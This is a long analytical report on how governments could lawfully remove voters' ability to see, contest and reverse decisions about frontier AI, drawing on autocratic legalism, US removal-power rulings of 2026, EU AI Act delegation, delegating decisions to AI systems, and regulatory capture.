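# Legal routes by which advanced AI could hollow out democratic control while preserving its forms

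## What democratic control is and how lawful means can empty it

Democratic control is the power of voters, acting through elections, legislatures and courts, to learn of a public decision, contest it and change it. A coup destroys that power openly. Governments can also weaken it lawfully, for instance through a secrecy order, a thirty-year contract, or a statute that moves a decision to an official whom no minister can dismiss. Elections, parliament and the courts continue afterwards, but voters can no longer use them to change some decisions.

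The problem is older than artificial intelligence, but AI has widened it. Governments now make important decisions about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), such as who may release a model, who tests it and who sees the results. They also use AI to help make decisions in areas such as policing, the courts and the security services. The question is whether voters can still undo these decisions after the next election.

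Political scientists mostly define democracy by how a country chooses its rulers. *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg 2018) quotes Adam Przeworski's short definition: a system in which parties lose elections. *Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol 2015) summarises Robert Dahl's more demanding one: free and competitive elections, a vote for every adult, the civil liberties that elections need, and no unelected body, such as an army, with power over the elected leaders. Democratic control is narrower because it concerns single decisions. A country can change its government every four years and leave a particular decision unchanged. Turnover alone is also weak evidence of democracy. Varol points to Iran, where presidential elections in 1997 and 2005 produced surprise winners under an authoritarian system.

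### The five conditions of reversal

A decision is reversible when a newly elected majority can in practice undo it by ordinary lawful means. This requires five conditions: the decision must be visible, people must be able to contest it somewhere, the law must allow a change, the change must be practicable, and there must be enough time to make it. These five conditions of reversal are a working test devised for this report, not a legal doctrine or an established measure in political science. Small-town cases show how each condition can fail while the other four hold.

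Suppose a council pays a waste company twice the going rate and keeps the price confidential. A court would hear a complaint, the contract allows cancellation at a month's notice, and other companies would gladly take the work. Only visibility is missing, but because residents do not know the price, nobody complains.

Suppose a licensing office refuses a woman a permit for a food stall. The refusal and the reason for it are public, and the council could amend its licensing rules at the next meeting. But she cannot contest the refusal, because no tribunal, court or committee hears appeals from the office, so nobody outside it has to consider whether the refusal was right.

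Legal change fails when the law stops a town from doing something it has the practical means to do. For example, a family gives the town a park under a deed that permanently forbids building there, and years later the town badly needs a school. Everyone knows about the deed, a judge will hear arguments about it, and the builders are ready, but the law still forbids the school. Practical change fails when the town may lawfully make a decision but can't carry it out. If an earlier council sold the land under the tram line and houses now stand on it, the present council may lawfully hold hearings and vote to bring back the tram, but the vote won't restore the line.

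Time is the easiest condition to overlook. A council might issue a permit to fell an avenue of old trees, post public notice, offer a right of appeal and keep full power to withdraw the permit. But if an appeal takes six weeks and the felling takes a morning, the trees could be gone before the appeal is decided.

Most real cases are less clear-cut. The conditions can be met to different degrees, and they depend on one another. People rarely contest what they cannot see, and a long delay can make an easy change difficult. Practicability is the hardest of the five to judge, since a government can do nearly anything if it accepts enough sacrifice. The condition can reasonably be said to have failed when the sacrifice is greater than any realistic government would accept, though people will disagree about where that point lies.

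Hollowing is the loss of one or more of these conditions while elections, legislatures and courts formally continue.

### Autocratic legalism and its relatives

The best-known account of lawful damage to democracy centres on an ambitious leader. Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist at Princeton, uses the term "autocratic legalism" for cases where elected leaders use lawful measures to remove the checks on their own power. The political scientist Javier Corrales had earlier used the term for Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, but Scheppele puts more weight on the making of new law. Her warning sign is an elected leader who mounts a sustained attack on the institutions meant to check him, or on the rules that hold him to account, and cites his election victory as the reason. The leader's ideology is a poor guide, since her cases come from both the left and the right. Scheppele (2025), in *Rights into Structures*,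 observes that such leaders attack checks and balances but avoid mass violations of human rights, which the public has learned to fear from twentieth-century dictators.

Hungary after 2010 is her model case. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in a one-chamber parliament, where a single two-thirds vote could amend the constitution. The government targeted the courts, the media, the public prosecutor, the tax authority and the election commission early. It put loyalists into public posts and lengthened their terms so that they would outlast an ordinary government. It changed parliamentary procedure to shut opposition members out of debate, and it rewrote the electoral rules before the 2014 election. Governments that follow this pattern usually proceed in roughly the same order. They win a fair election and control of the legislature, then take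 control of the courts, the civil service and the independent agencies. Next they put pressure on the media and the opposition, and near the end they change the election rules that would let voters object.

This order is only a tendency. Scheppele stresses in *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* that democracies break down where they are already weak. In a one-chamber parliamentary system, the courts provide most of the separation of powers, which makes them the obvious target. Where the party system is crumbling, an unvetted outsider can sweep an election. Studies of Brazil, India and South Africa found further variation. De Sa e Silva reports in *Autocratic Legalism 2.0* that leaders who lacked the votes for constitutional change used decrees, executive orders and gaps in existing law. Some of the damage also stopped short of autocracy, as in Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro and South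 Africa under Jacob Zuma. The use of these lesser legal tools is important for AI because governments rarely need a constitutional amendment to classify a test result or sign a software contract.

Each step can look normal because it is normal in some other country. Many countries have a retirement age for judges. When Hungary lowered its own, the most senior judges had to leave. Court presidents came from their ranks, so nearly half of the lower-court presidencies opened up for new appointments. Scheppele's best example is electoral districts. American politicians may draw district lines to suit themselves, but the fifty states do this separately and the districts must be nearly equal in population. German districts may be up to 15 percent above or below the average size, but Germany allots seats in proportion to the national vote, so the variation does little harm. A government that combines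 the American freedom over lines with the German freedom over size, without the rules that limit their effects, can make its opponents' districts about 35 percent larger than its own (1.15 divided by 0.85). It can then win with fewer votes than its rivals.

Monitors who work from a checklist tend to miss this harm because it lies in how features combine. *Autocratic legalism*, by the political scientist McGee, points out that a monitor who asks whether the courts function will find that they do, since judges still decide cases, even though the government has chosen some of those judges by dubious means.

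Scheppele expected voters to find such leaders impossible to remove once the leaders had destroyed the constitutional system. That part of the theory now needs correcting, because Orbán lost the election on 12 April 2026. The Tisza party of his challenger, Péter Magyar, took 141 of the 199 seats, according to the final count in *Explaining Hungary's Paradox*, from the European Center for Populism Studies. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele 2026) recounts how Magyar beat the system Orbán had rigged and used it against him. Autocratic legalism makes such leaders much harder to remove, but it does not always prevent their removal.

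Several related concepts overlap with this one, and the most demanding is what Huq and Ginsburg call constitutional retrogression. It requires substantial decay in competitive elections, in rights of speech and association, and in the rule of law. All three must decay incrementally and at roughly the same time, though each step may be innocuous. Huq and Ginsburg test this definition on the New Deal, the expansion of the American federal government in the 1930s. Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom of presidents serving at most two terms, and he tried to pack the Supreme Court. But the government did not block rival parties, narrow the franchise or notably reduce freedom of speech, so they conclude that the New Deal was not a retrogression.

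In what Varol calls stealth authoritarianism, a government pursues anti-democratic ends through legal mechanisms that respectable democracies also have. Its aim is to erode partisan alternation, the passing of power from one party to another. For example, it might sue journalists for libel instead of jailing them, or prosecute opponents for tax evasion. Varol notes that when critics object to Russia's criminal libel law, officials can reply that Canada, Italy and the United States have criminal libel laws too. Because the term describes practices, it can apply to a country that is otherwise democratic.

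Landau (2013), in *Abusive Constitutionalism*, looks at a narrower set of tools: amending or replacing a constitution to make a state significantly less democratic. Poland's Law and Justice party, in power from 2015, could not amend the constitution. McGee explains that it instead used ordinary statutes to weaken the Constitutional Tribunal and fill it with friendly judges. Poland is therefore a case of autocratic legalism but not, strictly, of abusive constitutionalism.

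An open coup breaks the legal order all at once. Huq and Ginsburg classify it as authoritarian reversion, a rapid and nearly complete collapse of democracy, which also includes seizing power through a state of emergency. Such reversion has become rare. They cite a study by Gero Erdmann in which only five of 52 cases of democratic backsliding over thirty years ended in a full change from democracy to authoritarian rule. But the line between coups and lawful methods is not always clear. *On Abusive Constitutionalism*, a reply to Landau on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, objects that earlier coup-makers also debated the status of the constitution and in one case never formally abrogated it.

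### What hollowing is and what it only resembles

These concepts concern the people who hold power and the chance of removing them, while hollowing concerns a decision and can happen even as governments change. This definition is so broad that hollowing is easy to confuse with things democracies do every day.

Bad policy does not by itself hollow out democratic control. If a parliament halves unemployment benefit and many voters think this cruel, the next parliament can restore the money. Huq and Ginsburg similarly treat illiberal policies and even grave inequality as compatible with democracy in the procedural sense they use. A government that let companies release any AI model without tests might be reckless, but voters would still control the rule if it were set by a public statute that the next majority could repeal.

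Rights that courts protect against majorities are a harder case. When a court strikes down a ban on opposition newspapers, it frustrates the present majority but preserves the means by which another majority can form. Rights of speech, association and voting help keep every other decision visible and open to contest. A right not to be tortured, however, simply takes an option away from voters. Under a strict reading of the five conditions, it would score lower on legal change, because an ordinary majority cannot repeal it. The case for not calling it hollowing is that the limit is public, judges must defend it with reasons, a known amendment procedure exists, and the beneficiaries are ordinary people, not office-holders. Someone who believes that majorities should have the last word on everything will not accept this, and no definition will settle the disagreement. Nor does a court's involvement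 rule out hollowing. Landau and Dixon (2020) collect examples of would-be authoritarians who captured courts and then used them against democracy, because people are slower to suspect a judgment than a decree.

Many legislatures deliberately precommit by insulating the central bank, which means legally protecting it from direction or dismissal by elected politicians. They do this because they don't trust themselves with interest rates before an election. Voters give up control of each rate decision but keep control of the arrangement, as long as the bank rests on an ordinary statute. They lose some of that control too if repeal needs a two-thirds vote, as it does for many subjects in Hungary, or if nobody outside the bank still knows how to do its job.

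Dixon and Landau (2022) argue in *Healing Liberal Democracies* that governments erode and repair constitutional democracies by the same mechanisms, whether constitutional amendment, statute or executive practice. The legal instrument therefore does not distinguish erosion from repair, and judging a change requires checking how far the five conditions still hold afterwards.

A thought experiment puts the definition under more strain. Imagine a country with free elections, a lively press and parties that alternate in office. One rule decides which AI models companies may release. The rule is secret. The official who sets it answers to nobody, in parliament or in court, and engineers have built it into systems that no ministry can replace. (The secrecy, at least, has a real counterpart in the secret testing framework of the United States.)

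Visibility plainly fails. Contest fails too, even before a willing judge, because a company can hardly argue against a rule it cannot read. Practical change fails because the ministries depend on systems they cannot replace. Legal change is still possible, since parliament could abolish the official's power tomorrow. Whether a change could come in time depends on which kind of mistake the rule makes. A model that is wrongly blocked can still be released next year, but if the rule wrongly lets one through and people all over the world download its files, no later vote can reverse the release.

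Hollowing has therefore occurred, but the older concepts mostly do not cover it. The case does not meet Varol's test, because parties still alternate in power, or Landau's, because nobody has changed the constitution. Huq and Ginsburg's test requires elections, speech and the rule of law to decay together, and here at most the rule of law has suffered. Only Dahl's objection to unelected bodies with power over elected leaders comes close to describing the case.

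Hollowing as defined here does not require bad intent, so an observer need not establish anyone's motives. By contrast, Scheppele's legalistic autocrats want to monopolise power, and Varol's definition depends on anti-democratic ends, though he admits that these are not always clear. The official in the thought experiment may be honest. Perhaps she hides the rule because it describes dangerous capabilities, and perhaps she bought the only software that worked. Voters are in the same position as if she had been plotting. Leaving out intent makes the definition broad. Read literally, it also covers the council that let someone fell its trees in a morning, though only a little democratic control was lost. Any verdict must therefore weigh how much depends on the decision and how good the reasons for the power were. Intent still matters for the remedy, because an honest official will probably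 accept a confidential review by a parliamentary committee, while a schemer will look for a way round it.

### The argument in premises

The central argument has three premises:

1. Voters can reverse a public decision only while all five conditions of reversal hold.
2. Governments can remove each condition with legal powers that ordinary democracies already have.
3. Advanced AI gives governments new reasons to use those powers, and new means.

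If the premises are true, a democracy can lose control of important decisions about AI, or decisions made with it, without anyone breaking the law or cancelling an election. How likely this is depends on how well courts, legislatures and rival governments resist it.

The claim that reversal needs all five conditions is partly true by definition, since the conditions spell out what undoing a decision involves. But the list is too strict if later majorities have regularly undone decisions with a condition missing. We can check this against the record of courts, federal systems and elections as barriers to hollowing. Hungary offers a hint. Its new government has the votes to change any law, but Scheppele warns in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* that entrenched office-holders can still obstruct it, so changing the law may not change what happens in practice.

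The claim about ordinary legal powers needs evidence for each power separately. Classification, a formal decision that makes disclosure unlawful, removes visibility. Deference, the practice by which a court accepts the government's judgment instead of deciding afresh, removes the chance to contest a decision. Treaties and entrenched rules restrict legal change, and preemption, the displacement of state or local law by national law, prevents voters from obtaining that change at the state or local level. Long contracts and automated administration make change infeasible, and emergency powers let a government act before anyone can respond. Delegation to expert bodies and capture by the regulated industry can damage several of these conditions at once. Most of these powers have long histories and respectable purposes, so the evidence must include cases in which a power did remove a condition,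 not only arguments that it could. It must also include cases in which a safeguard, such as a sunset clause (an expiry date written into the law), prevented that.

The premise about AI is the newest and has the least support so far. Some of that support is reasoning. A government that thinks a model could help someone build a weapon has an argument for secrecy and haste that it would not have for ordinary products, and a ministry that replaces its clerks with software may find in five years that nobody remembers how to do the work by hand. On current practice, Huq told an interviewer, Gultasli, in *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, that the adopters of AI tools are at present mostly powerful, centralised actors. In the public sector, the most significant applications that scholars have studied are in criminal law, social control and national security,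 where the state uses coercion and often works opaquely. The state also depends on a handful of companies. Huq's examples are Amazon Web Services, which provides much of the American government's computing capacity, and Palantir, which provides many of its predictive tools. Opacity bears on whether people can see and contest what the state does, and dependence on suppliers bears on whether they can change it in practice.

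This is one scholar's reading of a field, given in conversation and without figures. AI might strengthen the conditions of reversal, for example by helping a small newspaper read ten thousand pages of contracts or helping a defendant find the flaw in an official decision. Huq grants this potential but finds it very hard to name such projects that operate at scale. A sceptic could also say that nuclear weapons brought secrecy, haste and dependence on a few contractors long before AI, so the word "new" in the premise is an overstatement. If so, AI is a further instance of an old problem, and the constitutional responses to earlier instances are all the more relevant. Deciding between these views requires looking at cases where governments have already used AI, or fear of it, to justify secrecy, emergency action or a transfer of power.

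## Delegating AI decisions to expert bodies

A legislature delegates when it gives decision-making power to an executive, an agency or a private body. All modern legislatures do this, partly because they lack technical expertise and move slowly, and both reasons apply fairly strongly to AI. Few members of parliament can judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge in an AI model works. A statute that takes two years to pass may describe models that are no longer sold, while an agency could revise its own rule in months.

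Legislatures also delegate to limit their own power, as they do with central banks. Workers and lenders expect politicians to cut interest rates before an election despite their promises about inflation, so they ask for higher wages and higher interest in advance, which undermines those promises even before politicians break them. Economists call this the problem of time consistency, and Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* presents central bank independence as a familiar answer to it. Paul Tucker, who held senior posts at the Bank of England until 2013, told Fox (2018), in *A Central Banker's Plea for Less Power*, that this was the good reason for shielding central bankers from politics, and that there were also not-so-good ones.

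Each reason for delegating calls for a different arrangement. If a legislature only lacks knowledge, it can ask experts for published advice and keep the decision, as *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* points out in The Regulatory Review. If it lacks speed, it can give the decision to a minister, whom it can still question and voters can still remove. Only the need to make a believable long-term promise is a strong reason to insulate the decision from elected politicians.

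Legislatures keep several controls over the bodies they empower. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes most of the American ones, which are well developed. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance, it must say so very clearly. The agency must publish a proposed rule, take public comments, consider the whole record and give its true reasons. Judges then check whether it did so, even when they cannot tell whether the final rule is right. Congress also controls most agencies' budgets, and the president can dismiss their heads, in some cases only for misconduct or neglect.

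These controls make decisions easier to see and challenge, but they can slow down change. In 1981 the Reagan administration's road-safety agency scrapped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court sent the decision back in 1983 because the agency had not explained why it could not simply require airbags. An elected government could still change the policy, but it had to justify the change first.

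### Tucker's tests for insulation

Tucker's 2018 book *Unelected Power* offers the best-known tests for when a democracy may insulate a decision-maker. A later presentation of the argument, also titled *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2023), gives three criteria: the public's preferences about the purpose should be broadly settled, there should be a real problem of credible commitment, and the job should not involve big choices about distribution or high-level values. Tax and social security therefore stay with politicians. A review of the book, The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), lists two more requirements: a clearly specified goal, and accepted policy instruments that people can confidently expect to work.

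Central banks are the model case. In Britain the Treasury sets the inflation target, which has long been 2 percent, and the Bank of England decides how to reach it. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the chancellor. A voter who knows no economics can see whether the Bank has done what parliament asked. Tucker adds that a specific objective also leaves politicians with less to gain from appointing their friends, because the appointees cannot choose the goal.

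Even this model case is weaker than it looks. The American Interest notes that few delegations meet all the criteria, and that Tucker accepts that legislatures almost never specify a goal clearly enough, though he does not conclude that they should stop delegating. The criteria are more useful for identifying concerns about a delegation than for deciding whether it is acceptable.

AI regulation does badly on most of these criteria. Inflation can be measured, but nobody can observe the catastrophes that a regulator prevented, and a quiet year may be the result of good rules or luck. A regulator could count the models it tested or the hours it spent on each, but these figures measure effort rather than results. The instruments are also immature. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the ability is absent. Tucker contrasts environmental policy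 with financial stability on whether public preferences are settled, and AI looks more like environmental policy. People disagree about how much risk to accept for faster medicine or cheaper services, who should bear the loss of jobs, and whether a few companies should hold so much power. An official who settled those questions over a fourteen-year term would be making political decisions.

The difficulty of keeping promises does support insulating some AI decisions from politics. A government may sincerely promise to stop any model that fails a safety test, and then face a failed test three weeks before an election, when the model belongs to the country's most valuable company and a foreign rival is about to release its own. The temptation to break that promise closely resembles the temptation to cut interest rates for political gain. But it supports giving an independent body only a narrow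 task, such as running the test and publishing the result, under a standard that the legislature has set. Choosing what to test already involves values, as a critic could point out, and this is a reason for the legislature to name the dangers it cares about instead of asking for "safety".

### The American dilemma after June 2026

Until recently Congress could have tried any of these designs. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The FTC, which polices competition and consumer fraud, had five commissioners who served seven-year terms. Congress set up dozens of agencies in a similar way.

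President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, telling them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies for penalties. The majority reasoned that these are executive powers, that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that he must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it without cause.

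Chief Justice Roberts's argument is about voters as much as about text. If power is spread among officials whom the president cannot dismiss, he argued, voters cannot tell who is responsible for a bad decision. With one person in charge, they know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that protecting commissioners from dismissal often just makes them more obedient to Congress, rather than taking the commission out of politics.

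If the five seats on an insulated commission fall vacant over seven years, a president makes about three appointments in a four-year term, and some of those only replace the president's own allies. Voters who elected a president to change the AI rules could wait most of the term for a majority that supports the change.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution values continuity and impartiality as well as accountability to the president. A regulator who can be fired for any reason can be made to reward friends and punish enemies. She also denied that the old FTC had been beyond the president's influence. Presidents chose its chair, influenced its budget and could still dismiss commissioners for cause, and its priorities visibly shifted from Bush to Obama to Trump to Biden. She argued that without protection from dismissal, the other safeguards would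 fail too. A rule that no party may hold more than three of the five seats means little if the president can fire everyone from the other party. On the day of the ruling, the FTC had two members left.

The dissent has the better evidence on how the old system worked in practice. The majority also expects rather too much of voters. A presidential election is a single vote on everything from war to petrol prices, so a rule about AI testing will seldom decide the result, and a second-term president cannot stand again.

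Justice Gorsuch's concurrence is the most useful opinion for thinking about AI. He agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress had given these agencies broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, possibly because it thought the president would not control them, but now he does. To take a power back, Congress must pass a law, and a president who likes the power will veto it. Gorsuch calls this a ratchet because a simple majority can give the power away, but it may take two-thirds of both houses to recover it.

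Suppose Congress lets an official in the Commerce Department block any AI model that poses an "unreasonable risk" (members have proposed regulators of roughly this kind). If the law protects her from being dismissed at will, voters cannot change her policy by electing a new president, though after *Slaughter* that protection is probably unconstitutional. If the president can dismiss her at will, he can tell her to approve a donor's model and delay a critic's, and a simple majority in Congress could not override his veto of a bill repealing her power.

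Congress can reduce the second danger by defining the risk narrowly, controlling the money and putting an expiry date in the statute. An expiry date makes the power easier to end than to keep, because it lapses unless both Congress and the president agree to renew it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) describes how this worked with the country's early central banks. The First Bank's charter lapsed in 1811. Congress voted to extend the Second Bank's charter in 1832, but Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill and then easily won re-election. Voters could end an insulated institution, but an expiry date can remove a good regulator as easily as a bad one. Those voters and their children lived through financial panics that the Court blames in no small part on Jackson's campaign.

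*Cook* was the companion case, decided the same day by five votes to four. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged mortgage fraud. The Court left her in office for the time being because he had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond. It also upheld the governors' protection from dismissal without cause, reasoning that the country has kept monetary policy away from politicians since the First Bank of the United States. The lower courts still have to decide whether the allegations amount to cause, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains.

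An AI regulator looks unlikely to win the same exception as the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far, and suggests that the Court may look for founding-era institutions that resemble the agency in question. The founders had banks, but nothing like an AI regulator. Giving the job to the Fed would also be risky, because the ruling does not cover new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy, according to a footnote in *Cook*.

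A body that tested models and published the results, but could not license or fine anyone, might still qualify for protection. The majority in *Slaughter* repeated a distinction from an older case between the power to take people to court, which is executive, and powers that only investigate and inform. No court has settled whether this distinction would protect such a body, and the older case concerned information gathered to help Congress legislate. Still, testing and publishing is close to the narrow task that Tucker's tests would allow.

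The federal government's existing testing centre has no such protection. The Biden administration set it up in 2023, without an act of Congress, as the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tested models under voluntary agreements with companies and had no power to block a release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also without an act of Congress, and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. He also told it to resist foreign regulation he considered burdensome.

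The centre passes the test of reversal in a sense, because an election changed its purpose within months. The change is also good evidence that Americans have no settled preference about what such a body is for, and it shows how little control a legislature has over an institution it did not create by statute.

Courts have meanwhile taken back some of the power to interpret regulatory statutes. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now interpret such statutes themselves. Congress may still expressly give an agency discretion, but judges decide the limits of that discretion. In *Cook* the Court applied the same rule to the president's power to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor.

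For the imaginary official in the Commerce Department, this means a company could ask a judge to decide whether "unreasonable risk" covers, say, the loss of jobs. The official's decisions become easier to challenge, and a president cannot expand the statute's reach just by appointing someone who reads it more broadly. But a newly elected president can no longer count on courts to defer when his officials read an old statute in a new way. If models change and the statute's words no longer fit, only Congress, which acts slowly, can amend them.

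### The European chain

The European Union delegates AI decisions through several levels, and different people can change the rules at each one. The AI Act of 2024, a law passed by the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers, sets the general duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, fills in some of the detail and enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Codes of practice and technical standards describe how companies can comply.

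| Link | Who writes it | Who can change or withdraw it | What the EU courts can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | The same institutions, by the same procedure | Annul it in whole or part |
| Technical thresholds | Commission | Commission; Parliament or Council can object to a change or revoke the power | Annul the Commission's act |
| AI Office | Commission, by its own decision | Commission | Annul binding decisions the Commission takes on its work |
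| Code of practice | Outside experts convened by the AI Office | The drafters and the AI Office; each company can decline to sign | Review binding Commission decisions that rely on it |
| Harmonised standards | Private European standards bodies | The same bodies rewrite them; the Commission can refuse or withdraw recognition | Interpret them, and annul the Commission's recognition |

The thresholds are under the tightest political control. Under the Act as passed, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so faces stricter duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can change that figure, but either Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, extendable by another three. The US Supreme Court took this kind of veto away from Congress in 1983.

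Unlike the FTC, the AI Office is part of the Commission's own staff, so the commissioners can redirect it whenever they like. The obstacles to voter control are in the institutions above it. Parliament cannot introduce a bill to amend the Act; it can only ask the Commission to propose one. It can dismiss the Commission, but only as a whole and with two-thirds of the votes cast. A country that votes out its government changes only one of the 27 seats on the Council. A European majority can still get a different AI policy, but it needs favorable results in several elections and a Commission willing to act.

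Politicians have less say over the code of practice and technical standards that sit below the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, which covers general-purpose models, with contributions from roughly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it some other way. Harmonised standards work similarly, mainly for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write them. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. Industry has a strong voice in both processes, which raises the risk of capture.

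EU law has limited this sort of delegation since 1958. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, but not wide discretion to make policy, because that would shift responsibility to someone else. The Court relaxed this *Meroni* doctrine in 2014, when it allowed an EU financial agency to ban the short selling of shares under conditions set by legislation.

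The AI Office raises no *Meroni* problem, because the Commission has kept the power in-house. Delegation to standards bodies is harder to justify. Those who write a standard on bias or human oversight must decide how much error is tolerable and for whom, a value choice of the kind Tucker would leave to the legislature. The official defence is that standards are voluntary and that the Commission checks them before recognising them. In practice, a small company will rarely pay lawyers to prove compliance another way when it can safely follow a recognised standard. The defence therefore holds only if the Commission checks the standards thoroughly, which requires staff with enough expertise to have written them.

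Citizens also used to have trouble reading these rules, because the standards bodies sell the texts and claim copyright in them. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the Commission for four standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, but on 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The ruling restored some public access, but it did not abolish the copyright or order the standards bodies to publish all their standards online.

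Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to source code, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, though the Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or raise the fine. For models already on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. A recall can work when the company runs the model on its own servers, but for open models, whose files anyone can download, the Commission would have to act before release.

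### Delegating the decision to an AI system

All these arrangements assume that the expert is a person. Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, asks what happens when it is an AI system. He thinks that nearly everyone in AI governance already uses chatbots for research and editing, and that institutions designed by AI will probably outperform those designed by humans if models keep improving. He compares a person supervising a capable AI system to a legislature that has created an agency. In both cases, the supervisor knows less than the expert, whose goals may come to differ from the supervisor's. Lawmakers and judges have worked on this problem with agencies for a century, so some of their tools may carry over to AI.

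He would have people delegate for limited purposes, require reasons and a fixed procedure, make the system consider public comments, and keep some matters for humans. He applies this to three jobs companies do now. An AI system might propose thresholds for giving a model a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject them. It might decide where to send red teams, the testers who attack a model to find its faults. Or it might allocate computing power among users, who could one day need appeal rights like those of welfare recipients.

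In one respect, an AI official could be easier to supervise than a human one. Researchers can study a model's internal workings and read its written reasoning, and Caputo hopes this will give a fuller guarantee than human agencies offer. An auditor could also give the system the same case a thousand times with one fact changed, which would be impractical with a civil servant.

But the legal tools depend on things that an AI system may lack. When a judge demands an agency's true reasons, the court can compare the official account with memos and emails, and witnesses can go to prison for lying. A model's explanation is itself output and may not match the process that produced the decision. Control over budgets and the threat of dismissal influence people because they want to keep their jobs. A government can replace a model, but it may have to buy the replacement from one of the companies it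 regulates. A testing centre that used a leading company's model to decide which models need testing would depend on that company's product to judge the company.

If Congress doubts an agency, it can get a second opinion from professors, retired officials and the industry's own scientists. Once an AI system outperforms all of them, the only competent check may be another AI system, perhaps one trained on much the same data. The accountable person in Caputo's first example would then sign thresholds she cannot assess, and would probably sign nearly all of them.

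After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the official who chooses the AI system and writes its instructions, a difficulty that Caputo, writing in 2025, could not have considered. A president who wanted a thousand decisions to go a certain way used to need the cooperation of many civil servants, some of whom would object, leak or resign. With an AI system, he might need only a new paragraph in its instructions. This would preserve the chain of responsibility that the majority valued while removing the people who could slow down an abuse.

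How easily people could undo a mistake is therefore a better guide to what they may delegate than how technical the task is. If an AI system sends the red team to the wrong place this month, managers can send the team elsewhere next month. A threshold that wrongly exempts a model from testing is much worse, because nobody examines the model and it may be in wide use before anyone finds the error. Caputo partly concedes this when he suggests that critical risk thresholds might be among the matters to reserve for humans, or at least to keep under close human direction. An agency that delegates such a task anyway would need some staff who still occasionally set thresholds by hand, so that it could take the job back.

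## Regulatory capture by AI companies

An agency that cannot set a threshold or run a test by itself will usually turn to the companies it regulates, because they employ most of the people who can. That dependence is one route to regulatory capture, in which an industry lastingly diverts its regulation from the public interest to its own. A captured rule may be too strict, if it shuts out competitors, or too weak, if it saves the industry money.

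### Stigler's theory and a stricter standard of proof

In the classic account of regulatory capture, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. A state can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, above all keep out new rivals. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new major carrier start up since its creation in 1938.

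Stigler argued that industries can defeat voters, who outnumber them, because following an issue takes more effort than it is worth to most voters. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 for each of some 200 million people. Studying the issue, finding allies and pressing a congressman to vote against the quotas would have taken far more than $25 worth of time. The oil companies had millions at stake, so the effort was worthwhile for them. Elections do not correct this, because people vote rarely and on everything at once. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes determined enemies of them all, while the people he has protected hardly notice.

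Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". His evidence also supported his thesis only weakly. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations won state licensing laws earlier, and he conceded that the results were not robust. More than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant.

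He also inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects, which Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, regard as a basic mistake. Nearly every regulation makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for winners will almost always find some. Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

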